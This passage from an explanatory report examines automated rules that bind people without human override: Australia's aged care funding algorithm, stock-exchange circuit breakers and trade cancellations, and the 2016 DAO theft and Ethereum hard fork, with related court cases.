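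The Ombudsman published its investigation report on October 26. According to EconoTimes, its main conclusion was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not tell from the available information how answers led to results. The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The office had been much gentler with Robodebt in 2017, when it accepted that the scheme was lawful.

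However, the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The report is good evidence that the process gives people too little protection from errors, but it does not show how many errors there are. Even a system that was right 99 percent of the time would need some way to deal with its errors, since 200,000 assessments a year would produce 2,000 wrong results.

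The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. In late November a Senate committee, whose recommendations do not bind the government, also called for an immediate law change to allow overrides. Its interim report, described in Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), linked flawed scoring to severe delays in care, higher costs and older people ending up in hospital.

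As of early December 2026, assessors still cannot change the funding level. The government expects a review process for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of both the classification and priority algorithms, with a report due in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

The review route may help people with rare conditions, depending on what counts as exceptional. It seems less suited to errors affecting a common condition, because those cases are not exceptional. The Ombudsman's proposal would cover them, since its only test is whether the result is right for the person. The independent review could do more than either by comparing the algorithm's results with those of experienced clinicians who assessed the same people without seeing its output. Nobody has yet published such a comparison.

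### Two Robodebt recommendations and the disability bill

The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry. Recommendation 17.1 called for a way to seek review of automated decisions, plain-language explanations, and public access to the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. Recommendation 17.2 called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

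Officials had recommendation 17.1 in mind before the launch. In an email of October 19, 2025, one of them wrote that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". This was true in the technical sense, since the algorithm consists of fixed rules and equations that a person can follow. A year later, the Ombudsman used the same phrase for a different problem, that outsiders did not have the equations. The official compared the algorithm's openness to that of the algorithm for care homes, whose equations were not in the rules either.

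The department published information about the classification algorithm on October 6, 2026, 11 months after the launch and less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed the publication but was not yet sure that outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result. If an expert can enter an applicant's answers and get the same level as the department, the applicant can find out whether an error lies in the answers or in the formula.

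Recommendation 17.2 is harder for a single department to fulfil, because the inquiry wanted a body to oversee automated decisions in general. The Attorney-General's Department explored a common legal framework in its 2024 paper, but neither the framework nor the auditing body appears to exist yet. Taylor Fry's review left out evidence that the algorithm worked well enough to replace the assessor's judgement, and such a body could have asked for that evidence before November 2025.

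Meanwhile, the government has been planning more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Weisenberger (2026), in *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health*, criticised the use of unaccountable algorithms in both programmes. As proposed, the 2026 NDIS bill extended automation to evaluative judgements, which require weighing the circumstances of a case instead of applying a fixed test. One example is deciding whether a particular support is reasonable for a particular person. The Administrative Review Council had advised leaving such decisions to people.

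Parliament passed the NDIS bill before the independent review of the aged care algorithms had reported. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*, the government agreed to amendments before the bill passed that strengthened safeguards for participants, including those who need continuous 24-hour care. Automating an evaluative judgement goes further than the aged care tool does on paper, because the Aged Care Rules set criteria for each level, which Parliament could have rejected. If a law requires only a reasonable decision, whoever writes the program also decides what "reasonable" means.

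## Automatic trading halts on stock exchanges

An exchange's program halts trading without anyone approving it first, and no broker may trade during the halt. These halts are therefore as binding as Australia's aged care budgets, but they follow a published threshold that is the same for everyone, and most end within minutes.

### Two ways to stop trading

American exchanges have two mechanisms. Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all stocks when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls a certain distance below the previous day's close. The exchanges convert the percentages into index points every day, as a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) page for investors explains. If the index closed at 7,000, the next day's thresholds would be:

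| Level | Fall | Index reaches | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6,510 | 15-minute halt |
| 2 | 13% | 6,090 | 15-minute halt |
| 3 | 20% | 5,600 | Market closes for the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day, and neither applies after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close.

The second mechanism, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), applies to one stock at a time. According to the LULD Plan's website, two data processors calculate the stock's average price over the previous five minutes and set a band around it. The band is 5 percent either way for most large companies and generally 10 percent for smaller ones. The large companies' bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

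Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $50. The band runs from $47.50 to $52.50, and no trade may take place outside it. A fund then starts selling heavily, buyers withdraw, and the lowest price at which anyone offers shares drops to $47.50. The stock enters a "limit state", which can last up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $47.50, or the sellers cancel their orders, trading continues. If neither happens, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which it may extend by another five.

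During the pause, traders can enter and withdraw orders before the exchange reopens the stock with an auction. If the auction price is $46.20, the new band runs from $43.89 to $48.51. The price has still fallen below $47.50, but the pause has given buyers time to find out whether there is bad news about the company or someone typed an extra zero by mistake.

Because the band moves with the average, a stock can lose much more than 5 percent in a day without a pause. Nvidia fell about 14 percent on November 20, 2026 (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Wall Street suffers historic losses as Dow, S&P 500 plunge into correction*). A fall of that size may never reach the edge of the band if it is spread over several hours. LULD guards against sudden price moves, while the market-wide breaker is based on the whole day's loss.

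### How exchanges got the power

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost almost 23 percent. The exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breakers the following year. Their thresholds were set in points, and as share prices rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage of the index. In October 1997, a fall of about 7 percent closed the market early, which many people in the industry thought was unnecessary. The exchanges then replaced the point thresholds with declines of 10, 20 and 30 percent in the Dow.

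The new thresholds proved too wide. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the Dow fell by about 9 percent and recovered much of the loss within minutes, without triggering a halt. According to the US stock exchange IEX (2020), the consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better. The exchanges narrowed the thresholds to their present levels and replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500. They and FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, also designed LULD to deal with sudden movements like that afternoon's, according to FINRA's *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan*.

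The exchanges write these rules, and the SEC must approve them. It approved both mechanisms as pilots on May 31, 2012, and they began operating in April 2013. LULD became permanent in 2019. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), an SEC order, made the New York Stock Exchange's version of the market-wide rules permanent. Halts during the pilots were as binding as they are now, but the exchanges had to present evidence and ask for the rules to continue. Australia's health department did nothing comparable before it removed aged care assessors' power to override an algorithm.

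Exchange staff have some discretion under LULD. If a stock is trading abnormally and its best bid or offer is outside the band, the listing exchange may pause it without waiting for a limit state. Staff can therefore add or lengthen a pause, but they cannot waive one the rule requires. This makes sense if a needless pause does less harm than a missed one, which is probably true of most five-minute pauses.

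### A thousand halts in one morning

LULD had its hardest test on August 24, 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after falls around the world. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* says the SEC counted 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Each affected product was halted more than three times on average, but 80 percent of all exchange-traded products had no halts.

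An ETF normally trades close to the value of its basket, because professional traders buy it when it is cheaper than the shares it holds and sell it when it is more expensive. That morning, other safeguards kept nearly half of the shares held by ETFs from trading at the open on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Traders could not tell what the baskets were worth, and many were presumably unwilling to buy. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, told a committee that some funds traded at "sharp discounts" to the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media.

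The pauses also had a flaw in how the first reference price was set. If no trade took place in a stock's opening auction, the processors used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. Suppose a stock is worth $50, but the only bid is $30 and the only offer is $60. The midpoint is $45, which gives a band of $42.75 to $47.25, so the stock cannot trade at its real value without a pause. The exchanges' analysis, summarised in a document on the SEC's website, found that most halts occurred in securities without an opening trade. Since July 2016, the processors have used the previous closing price in such cases.

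The error affected many stocks at once, just as a fault in a benefits formula affects many claimants, but the exchanges had a record of every halt and could see what the halted stocks had in common. They corrected the rule in 11 months, which did not help investors who had already sold ETFs at a fraction of their value.

### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide breaker first halted trading under its new thresholds at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it did so four times in eight trading days. The times and closing losses below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

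| Date | Index down 7% at | Loss at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index finished lower than the level at which trading had stopped. The breaker is meant to give people time to think, find cash and place orders, so it can succeed even if shares keep losing value, as they had good reason to in a pandemic. The working group concluded that the mechanism had "worked as intended" and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so they were assessing a system they or their employers had helped to run.

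*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more mixed results. Prices swung more just after trading resumed, and the gap between bids and offers widened, so trading became more expensive. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The study concluded that the halts had helped to stabilise the market.

Three of the halts came within six minutes of the 9:30 opening, one of them after one second, before most of the index's stocks had completed their opening auctions. The working group considered preventing such early halts but decided against it. It also found a mismatch with the futures market, where people trade contracts on the index overnight. Futures could fall no more than 5 percent overnight, and they had reached that limit before each of the three early halts. Sellers willing to accept lower prices had to wait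 for the stock market to open. The futures exchange CME widened its limit to 7 percent that October.

The group also wanted a second, independent calculation of the S&P 500. One company publishes the index, and if it got the number wrong, the exchanges could stop the whole market for no reason.

The breaker nearly stopped trading again in April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs. The S&P 500 lost 4.84 percent on April 3 and 5.97 percent on April 4, about one percentage point short of Level 1.

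### Which trades can be cancelled

A five-minute halt ends before anyone could hear an appeal against it, and a trader who wanted to sell during the halt cannot go back and sell at that time. Traders instead contest the prices of trades that went through just before or after a halt, or because no halt occurred.

After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those just before the plunge. They chose the 60 percent threshold that evening, when it was already clear who would gain from it. An investor who had sold at 59 percent below the earlier price did not get the sale cancelled.

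The SEC then approved more specific rules on "clearly erroneous" trades. A broker that is a member of the exchange generally has 30 minutes to ask for a review, so ordinary investors depend on their broker to notice the problem and act. An exchange official compares the trade with a reference price, usually the price of the last trade before it. During normal hours, the basic thresholds are 10 percent for stocks up to $25, 5 percent for those up to $50, and 3 percent for those above $50. In an event that affects 20 or more stocks, the threshold rises to 30 percent. If the official cancels a trade, the buyer gets the money back and the seller gets the shares back. A panel can hear an appeal, unless so many trades are affected that the exchange decides an immediate final ruling is necessary.

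A wider threshold can make sense for large events, even though they hurt more people, because cancelling a trade can also harm the other party. Suppose someone buys shares at $40 from a seller whose program has malfunctioned, and sells them elsewhere a minute later for $48. If the exchange cancels only the first trade, that person must still deliver shares they no longer have. When thousands of trades are in doubt, traders may stop buying because they cannot be sure their purchases will stand, just when the market most needs buyers.

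On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock-trading firms, started using new software but failed to install it on one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders without registering that customers' orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made some four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million. The exchanges cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30 percent. The rest stood, although nobody doubted that they were a mistake. Knight survived on $400 million from outside investors and merged with a competitor the next year.

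LULD was not yet in operation, and it might not have helped much. Most of Knight's losses came from buying slightly too high and selling slightly too low an enormous number of times, and such trades can stay inside a 5 percent band. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million for lacking controls that would have stopped the orders. The outcome was harsh on Knight's shareholders but fair to its counterparties, who had traded at displayed prices and could not have known that a program was malfunctioning.

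The argument for letting trades stand is weaker when the exchange makes the mistake. NYSE staff left a backup system running the night before trading opened on January 24, 2023, so the main system behaved as if the opening auctions for about 250 stocks had already taken place. Those stocks began trading without an auction to set a sensible first price. Shares in Walmart, McDonald's and other well-known companies jumped or dropped within seconds, and LULD paused trading in dozens of stocks. The NYSE cancelled more than 4,000 trades and told its members they could apply for compensation.

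On June 3, 2024, one of the two data processors that set the price bands published wrong ones after a software update, and the exchanges paused about 40 stocks that should have kept trading. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares had been worth more than $620,000 each, but trades appeared at $185.10. The NYSE cancelled those trades the same day and did not allow appeals.

While Berkshire was paused, some people placed orders to buy it at whatever price was available, apparently hoping to pay about $185. When trading resumed nearly two hours later, these orders pushed the price as high as $741,971. The broker Interactive Brokers asked the NYSE to cancel its customers' purchases, and the exchange refused. The firm took over many of the trades and lost about $48 million. The exchange's distinction between these purchases and the trades at $185 is defensible, because nobody could have believed that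 $185 was a real price, while the later buyers had chosen not to set a price limit. But they placed their orders while looking at a price that the exchanges' own systems had displayed.

Under changes that the SEC approved in 2022, trades inside the LULD bands generally stand, on the reasoning that the bands have already kept them near the market price. The rule prevents many disputes when the bands are right, but it makes an error in the bands harder to correct afterwards unless the exchange recognises that the bands were wrong.

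Exchanges can cancel trades because the shares and cash usually change hands at least a day later, through central institutions that keep the records. Transfers on a blockchain have no such delay.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. It halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if the index moved by 7 percent. On January 4, the first day of trading, the index fell 5 percent shortly after lunch. The loss reached 7 percent within a few minutes of trading resuming. On January 7, both halts came within half an hour of the opening, and the market traded for only about 15 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the breaker that night. Its spokesman acknowledged that the rule seemed to have had a "magnet effect", in which some investors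 sold early and hastened the fall.

*The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes the theory behind the magnet effect. Traders fear that a halt will trap them in shares they cannot sell, so they hurry to trade as the price approaches the limit. For example, if the index is down 6 percent and the market will close at 7, an investor who plans to sell over the next week is safer selling now. Other investors reason the same way, and their orders push the index to a threshold it might not otherwise have reached. Publishing the threshold makes the system fair and predictable, but it also makes a magnet effect possible because traders can act ahead of the halt.

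China's thresholds made the problem worse. Once the index had fallen 5 percent, a further drop of only about 2 percent would close the market. In the United States, an index that has fallen to Level 1 must lose about another 6.5 percent to reach Level 2, which triggers only a second short halt. Chinese shares were also very volatile, and daily falls of 5 percent had been common during the previous summer's crash.

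Factors besides the breaker were also pushing prices down that week. China's central bank was letting the currency weaken, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The Shanghai Composite, another Chinese index, lost 5.3 percent on January 11 and 6.4 percent on January 26, when the breaker was no longer in use. The breaker probably sped up the selling on January 4 and 7, though it is hard to say how far prices would have fallen without it.

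### Does a nearby threshold speed up selling?

*Critical Market Crashes* sets out the early arguments over trading halts, which predate China's breaker. Supporters said a halt would give brokers time to contact clients and collect the cash needed to cover their positions. Opponents warned that people would trade in anticipation of a halt and that it would prevent those who needed to sell from doing so. France, Switzerland and Israel had strict breakers during the 1987 crash and still suffered some of the largest losses, but the comparison is not very informative because their markets differed from others in many other respects.

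A magnet effect is difficult to measure because markets often keep falling for the same reason they started falling. An index that has lost 6 percent on very bad news may well lose another 1 percent whether or not a breaker exists. To show a magnet effect, researchers have to show that selling accelerates more than it would have without the threshold.

Much of the evidence comes from daily price limits on individual stocks, which stop trades beyond a set price but do not close the market. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) found no consensus in earlier research. A study of 439 stocks in Taiwan reported a magnet effect at both the upper and lower limits, and another study found one in South Korea. In US Treasury bond futures, researchers found that prices tended to turn back as they neared the limit. The 2018 study of Chinese stocks also found that trading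 cooled off. This evidence is of limited use for judging market-wide breakers, since an investor who cannot sell one stock at its limit can often sell another.

Simulations can separate the effect of a trading rule from the effect of bad news by comparing the same market with and without the rule. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which a mistaken order pushed prices down and some traders sold automatically to limit their losses. A price limit and a circuit breaker worked equally well when they had the same price range and time span. But the study covered only a single stock and a fall caused by an error. According to the paper, results might differ when an index has a circuit breaker and individual stocks do not, because traders may rush to sell as the index nears the limit.

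The best direct evidence on market-wide halts comes from a study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, of trades and quotes around the four halts of March 2020. According to the abstract carried by John Lothian News, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, the opposite of what the magnet theory predicts. The exchanges had an interest in this result, and four halts are a small sample. On March 16 the index reached the threshold one second after the opening, which left no time for a rush. March 18 was the only day when traders watched the index approach the threshold for a long period. On April 4, 2025, the index closed about a percentage point above the threshold without falling to it. These cases suggest that a magnet effect is weak or absent when the threshold is far from ordinary daily movements and the halt is short, and China's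 rule met neither condition.

### South Korea's ten halts in 2026

South Korea has recently had many more market-wide trading halts than the United States. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes if the main index, the KOSPI, stays more than 8 percent below the previous close for one minute (Lim, 2026). By mid-July 2026, this circuit breaker had stopped the market 13 times since 2000, including seven times that year (Financial News, 2026). The tenth halt of 2026 came on November 6, three minutes after the market opened (The Korea Times, 2026). There had been only six halts from 2000 through 2025.

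Five of the first seven halts followed the late-May launch of leveraged funds tied to Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, two chipmakers that make up a large part of the index. Small investors put about 78 trillion won ($54 billion) into KOSPI shares in May and June, according to Fortune (2026). A leveraged fund can add to a fall because it must sell after the price drops to keep its position at a fixed multiple of its investors' money. Suppose a fund offers twice a stock's daily return and has 100 billion won of investors' money, which gives it a position of 200 billion. If the stock falls 10 percent, the position shrinks to 180 billion and the investors' money to 80 billion. The fund now needs a position of only 160 billion, so it must sell 20 billion won's worth.

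Funds usually make this adjustment late in the day, so it might have contributed to the halt on June 23, which came about an hour before the close. It can hardly explain the halt at 9:03 in the morning, which followed a night of heavy selling of technology shares in New York. A magnet effect is also unlikely to have developed much in the three minutes of trading before that halt.

The regulator responded by changing the rules for the funds. From August 19, investors had to complete a mock trading session before buying single-stock leveraged products, and securities firms had to keep fund prices closer to the value of the funds' assets, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026). Raising the 8 percent threshold would have reduced the number of halts more directly but would not have addressed the price swings.

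## The DAO and the reversal of the 2016 theft

On June 17, 2016, an unknown person took about 3.6 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, worth more than $50 million, from an investment fund called The DAO. Nobody had the power to cancel the transfer the way a stock exchange can cancel a trade it considers clearly erroneous, and under the fund's terms, its code took precedence over any description of the code. Five weeks later, most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that let the investors recover the ether.

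### A fund with no managers

A blockchain is a record of who owns what, and thousands of computers hold identical copies of it. In 2016, operators known as miners gathered Ethereum's transactions into blocks and earned ether for each block that the rest of the network accepted. The other computers checked every new block against the rules and rejected any that broke them. Those rules exist only in the software that people choose to install, so a change becomes the rule when nearly everyone installs it. If one person edits their own software to award themselves a million ether, everyone else's computers reject the result.

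The DAO was a smart contract on Ethereum that paid out when someone sent it a transaction that met its conditions. Its name stands for decentralized autonomous organization, a body whose funds and rules are controlled by smart contracts and its members' votes. Slock.it, a small blockchain company, wrote the roughly 900 lines of code (DuPont, 2017, *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*). From April 30, 2016, people could exchange ether for tokens, at first 100 tokens for one ether, and the token holders would then vote on which projects to fund. The favourite was Slock.it's own plan for electronic locks that would let people rent out their homes.

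By late May the fund had raised almost 12 million ether, about 14 percent of all ether in existence. BitMEX Research's *Revisiting “The DAO”* (2017) puts its value at the time at about $150 million. DuPont's figure is higher, at $250 million, probably because the price of ether rose sharply in the following weeks.

The code's authority came from terms on the fund's website, which Bitcoin Magazine's *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights* reproduces. Under these terms, if a description conflicted with the code, "The DAO's code controls". People who did not understand the code were told not to buy tokens, although few investors can have been able to check it. However, Slock.it explained in its notes to the software that "contract" was only a programming term and that using the code did not in itself create a legally binding contract.

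### How one share paid out many times

An investor who wanted to leave had to "split" from the fund, which moved their share of the ether into a new "child" fund with the same code. The contract made the payment before updating the investor's balance, and Ethereum lets a recipient's own program run as soon as a payment reaches it.

Suppose the fund holds 1,000 ether and an attacker's share is 10. The attacker requests a split, and the contract checks their balance and pays 10 ether. The payment triggers the attacker's program, which requests another split. The contract has not yet set the balance to zero, so it pays another 10. After 20 rounds, the attacker has 200 ether, and the contract only then sets their balance to zero. Osterrieder (2025) compares this to a cash machine that lets someone keep withdrawing money before it updates their account. If the contract had set the balance to zero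 before paying, the second request would have paid nothing.

The flaw was already known. Peter Vessenes, a developer, had described this type of attack on June 9, and by June 14 programmers had proposed fixes for The DAO. But the fund had no easy way to update its code, and the token holders had not yet approved the changes when the attack began.

The stolen ether went into a child fund. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016), the first official notice, Vitalik Buterin wrote that the attacker could not withdraw any of it for about 27 days. Buterin was a co-founder of Ethereum and one of The DAO's 12 curators, who were supposed to vet proposals. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), a post on the blockchain researchers' blog Hacking Distributed, estimated that turning a child fund's holdings back into freely usable ether would take another 34 days. Honest investors faced the same delays.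 If they split off to escape, they would land in a child fund with the same flaw, and the attacker could follow them there.

On June 21 a group of volunteers, some of them connected with Slock.it and the Ethereum Foundation, used the same flaw as the thief to rescue about 8.1 million ether, some 70 percent of the money, by moving it into child funds that they controlled. But the thief and the volunteers could each attack the other's child funds. BitMEX Research thought such a contest could have gone on forever, with no one able to access the ether.

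### Was the code the agreement?

The slogan "code is law" comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who used it in 1999 to mean that software limits what people can do, much as law does. Opponents of a rescue used it to mean that a program's result should stand. The day after the attack, someone claiming to be the attacker published a letter, which Morris (2016) quoted in Fortune. The writer said they had studied the code, found a feature that rewarded splitting with extra ether, and "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether. According to CryptoCoinsNews, Buterin thought the letter's digital signature looked "shady", so the writer may have been an impostor.

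The blog Hacking Distributed argued this better, pointing out that calling something a bug requires a specification of what the program should have done, and The DAO had none apart from its code. It was also sure that if the attacker had lost money through a mistake, the developers would have kept it and told the attacker that this was how programmable money worked.

This complaint about the developers is fair, but nobody needed a technical specification to know that a member with a 10-ether share was not supposed to leave with 200. No one would put money into a fund that allowed it. The terms did warn that bugs could cause investors to lose everything, but accepting a risk of theft does not transfer ownership to the thief. A driver who parks under a sign reading "at owner's risk" may have no claim against the car park but still has one against whoever takes the car. The developers also denied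 that the code was a legal contract, which makes it hard to treat the code as the whole of a legal agreement.

The other objection was about everyone else on Ethereum. People used smart contracts because no company, official or majority could interfere with the result. Hacking Distributed asked how these contracts would be better than paper ones if a large enough group of losers could have a result changed. Ethereum Classic, the project that kept the old chain going, argued in its declaration of independence that the rescue violated immutability (valid entries in the ledger stay as they are) and fungibility (every unit of ether is as good as any other). This objection holds even if the attacker was plainly a thief, because it is about what the network's users may do to one another.

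Supporters of intervention replied that Ethereum's own rules allowed it. An open letter to the attacker, reposted in a discussion of *Why “the code is law hence no fork” position*, pointed out that the network's code leaves each miner free to choose which transactions to include. Miners could rely on that code just as the attacker had relied on the contract's code. Users were also free to install different software.

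That reply works well against the attacker but less well against a bystander who had never bought a DAO token and did not want the ledger edited, because the freedom to refuse was of limited use to individuals. Members of the mining pool Ethpool voted 65 percent against supporting the fork, but the operator supported it anyway because the other large pools did and a miner on the losing side could end up earning nothing. The people proposing the change were also not neutral. Several curators of The DAO held prominent positions at Ethereum, and many users had money at stake because the fund held 14 percent of all ether.

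### From a soft fork to a hard fork

The first plan was a soft fork, a tightening of the rules under which miners would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. It would have frozen the money without moving it. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) explained how miners could vote. Miners can slightly raise or lower the limit on how much computation each block may contain. Supporters would lower it from 4.7 million units, and the freeze would begin if the limit had fallen to 4 million or less by block 1,800,000, about six days later.

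Four days after that announcement, *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016) reported a serious flaw in the soft fork. Ethereum charges a fee for computation, which stops people from flooding it with pointless work. Under the soft fork, a miner would have to run a transaction to find out whether it touched The DAO's money, and if it did, discard it without collecting the fee. An attacker could therefore keep miners busy for free by sending huge calculations that ended with a forbidden withdrawal. Outsiders found the flaw in time because the code was public, and the developers dropped this first attempt at a fix.

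That left a hard fork, which would change the ledger itself. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote on July 15 that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. The foundation would use an informal vote, held with a tool called carbonvote, to choose the default setting in the most widely used Ethereum software. Anyone who owned ether could vote, and each vote was weighted by the amount of ether in the voter's account. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) gives the result as 87.28 percent in favour. It describes the voters as token holders, but ether owners with no stake in The DAO could also vote.

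Holders of only about 5 percent of all ether voted, and supporters held between 4 and 5 percent of the total. Buterin later cited the vote as an example of low participation, according to Finance Magnates' *Vitalik Buterin*. Voters also had very little time, and people with a large sum in The DAO had the most reason to pay attention. The vote bound nobody, since anyone could still change the default setting. But many people never do, and exchanges and miners wanted to be on the side that others would join.

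The fork took effect on July 20 at block 1,920,000. The new software added what Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) calls an "irregular state change", a one-off instruction to move about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the volunteers' child funds into a refund contract without their owners' signatures. It left the attacker's transactions on the ledger. About 85 percent of miners followed the fork. Token holders could then exchange every 100 tokens for one ether.

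According to CoinDesk, investors had withdrawn about 43 percent of the money within hours. BitMEX Research found that they had claimed 97.3 percent by November 2017. Few of the people harmed by Robodebt or Michigan's fraud system recovered so much so quickly. The refund was easier because the ledger recorded exactly how many tokens each account held and the thief had not yet been able to spend anything.

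The refund contract also gave its curators a power that The DAO had lacked. BitMEX Research noted that, as the contract's owners, they could withdraw all the remaining ether at any time. In January 2026 the people in charge of the unclaimed money announced that they would use about 75,000 ether, worth more than $220 million, to improve Ethereum's security, DL News reported. Most of it will earn interest-like rewards, which Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) estimates will provide $8 million a year for grants.

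### The chain that kept the theft

Some miners and users kept running the old software, and the chain they maintained became Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had owned ether before the fork now had the same amount on both chains. Buterin's *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) announced that the foundation would focus on the new chain, citing the vote and the choices of other developers. Exchanges began listing the old chain's currency within days, and at one point it traded at a third of ether's price.

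The split harmed people who had taken no side. The two chains accepted the same signed transactions, so someone could copy a payment made on one and repeat it on the other. A user who sent 10 ether to a shop might also lose 10 units of the old chain's currency. Ethereum Classic's declaration blamed the fork's developers for leaving out protection against this.

On the old chain the attacker kept about 3.6 million units, worth around $60 million in November 2017, roughly the value of the ether on the day of the theft. Even on that chain, code did not settle everything, because the volunteers still controlled the other 70 percent. They first tried to convert several million units into other currencies without telling the investors, and two exchanges froze much of the money. The volunteers then returned it in the old chain's currency through another refund contract.

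### Why Parity's users got no rescue

Sixteen months after the fork, Ethereum's users faced a similar request and refused it. Parity Technologies, a company co-founded by Gavin Wood, another of Ethereum's founders, had written a popular wallet that required several people to approve each payment. To save space, all the wallets shared code from one contract. Nobody had claimed ownership of that contract until November 6, 2017, when a user made themselves its owner and then deleted it, apparently by accident. The 587 wallets that depended on it still held 513,774 ether but no longer had the code to send it.

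In April 2018 developers proposed a hard fork that would restore the deleted code. In another coin vote, holders of about 55 percent of the participating ether opposed it and holders of 39 percent supported it, again with a tiny turnout. Parity did not try to force a chain split, and the funds stayed locked.

| | The DAO | Parity wallets |
|---|---|---|
| Ether affected | about 12 million | about 514,000 |
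| Share of all ether | about 14% | about 0.5% |
| Who would lose the ether after a rescue | the attacker | nobody |
| Time limit | a few weeks | none |
| Coin vote | 87% in favour | 55% against |

Parity's users arguably had a better claim to a fork than The DAO's investors. Nobody disputed who owned the ether, and the repair would have taken nothing from anyone. But only a few hundred wallets were affected, many of them belonging to companies, while The DAO had thousands of investors across the community. The ether could not be moved, so there was no deadline for a decision. Many people would also have seen a fork as a favour to Parity, which had written the faulty code and whose wallets thieves had already robbed through a different flaw that July.

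The first fork itself probably counted against a second. In 2016 people could call the rescue a unique emergency in a young system. By 2018 they had seen a chain split in two, far more businesses depended on Ethereum, and a second exception would have invited a third. Still, a user could not have worked out from any published rule that Ethereum would reverse one loss and not the other. Unlike American stock exchanges after the flash crash, Ethereum never adopted a standard for later cases. (Some later DAOs built in compulsory delays and emergency councils instead.)

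### What courts do with a program's result

Regulators and judges have mostly ignored the idea that code could replace law and have looked instead at what the people involved did. In July 2017 the SEC concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, a category that includes shares, so US investment law applied to their sale "regardless of the terminology or technology used". The SEC examined how the organisers had raised the money, but it brought no charges and did not decide who was entitled to the ether after the attack.

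A DAO's members can also face liability for what it does. Bitcoin Magazine had warned in a 2016 legal analysis that a court would probably treat an unincorporated DAO as an association or a general partnership, in which each partner may owe all the debts. In November 2024 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed on that theory against large investors in Lido DAO, which runs an Ethereum service. DAOs can avoid this problem by registering as limited liability companies in Wyoming, which has allowed this since 2021.

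The clearest support for letting an automated result stand comes from a Singapore case. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, an ordinary cryptocurrency exchange, caused its system to sell other customers' bitcoin to the trading firm B2C2 at a rate about 250 times better for B2C2 than usual. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the reversal broke the contract, whose terms made completed orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were an obvious mistake. Because programs have no knowledge of their own, the majority considered whether B2C2's programmer had written the software knowing of such a mistake or meaning to exploit one, and found that he had not. The DAO's attacker, who wrote a program to exploit a fault, would have failed that test.

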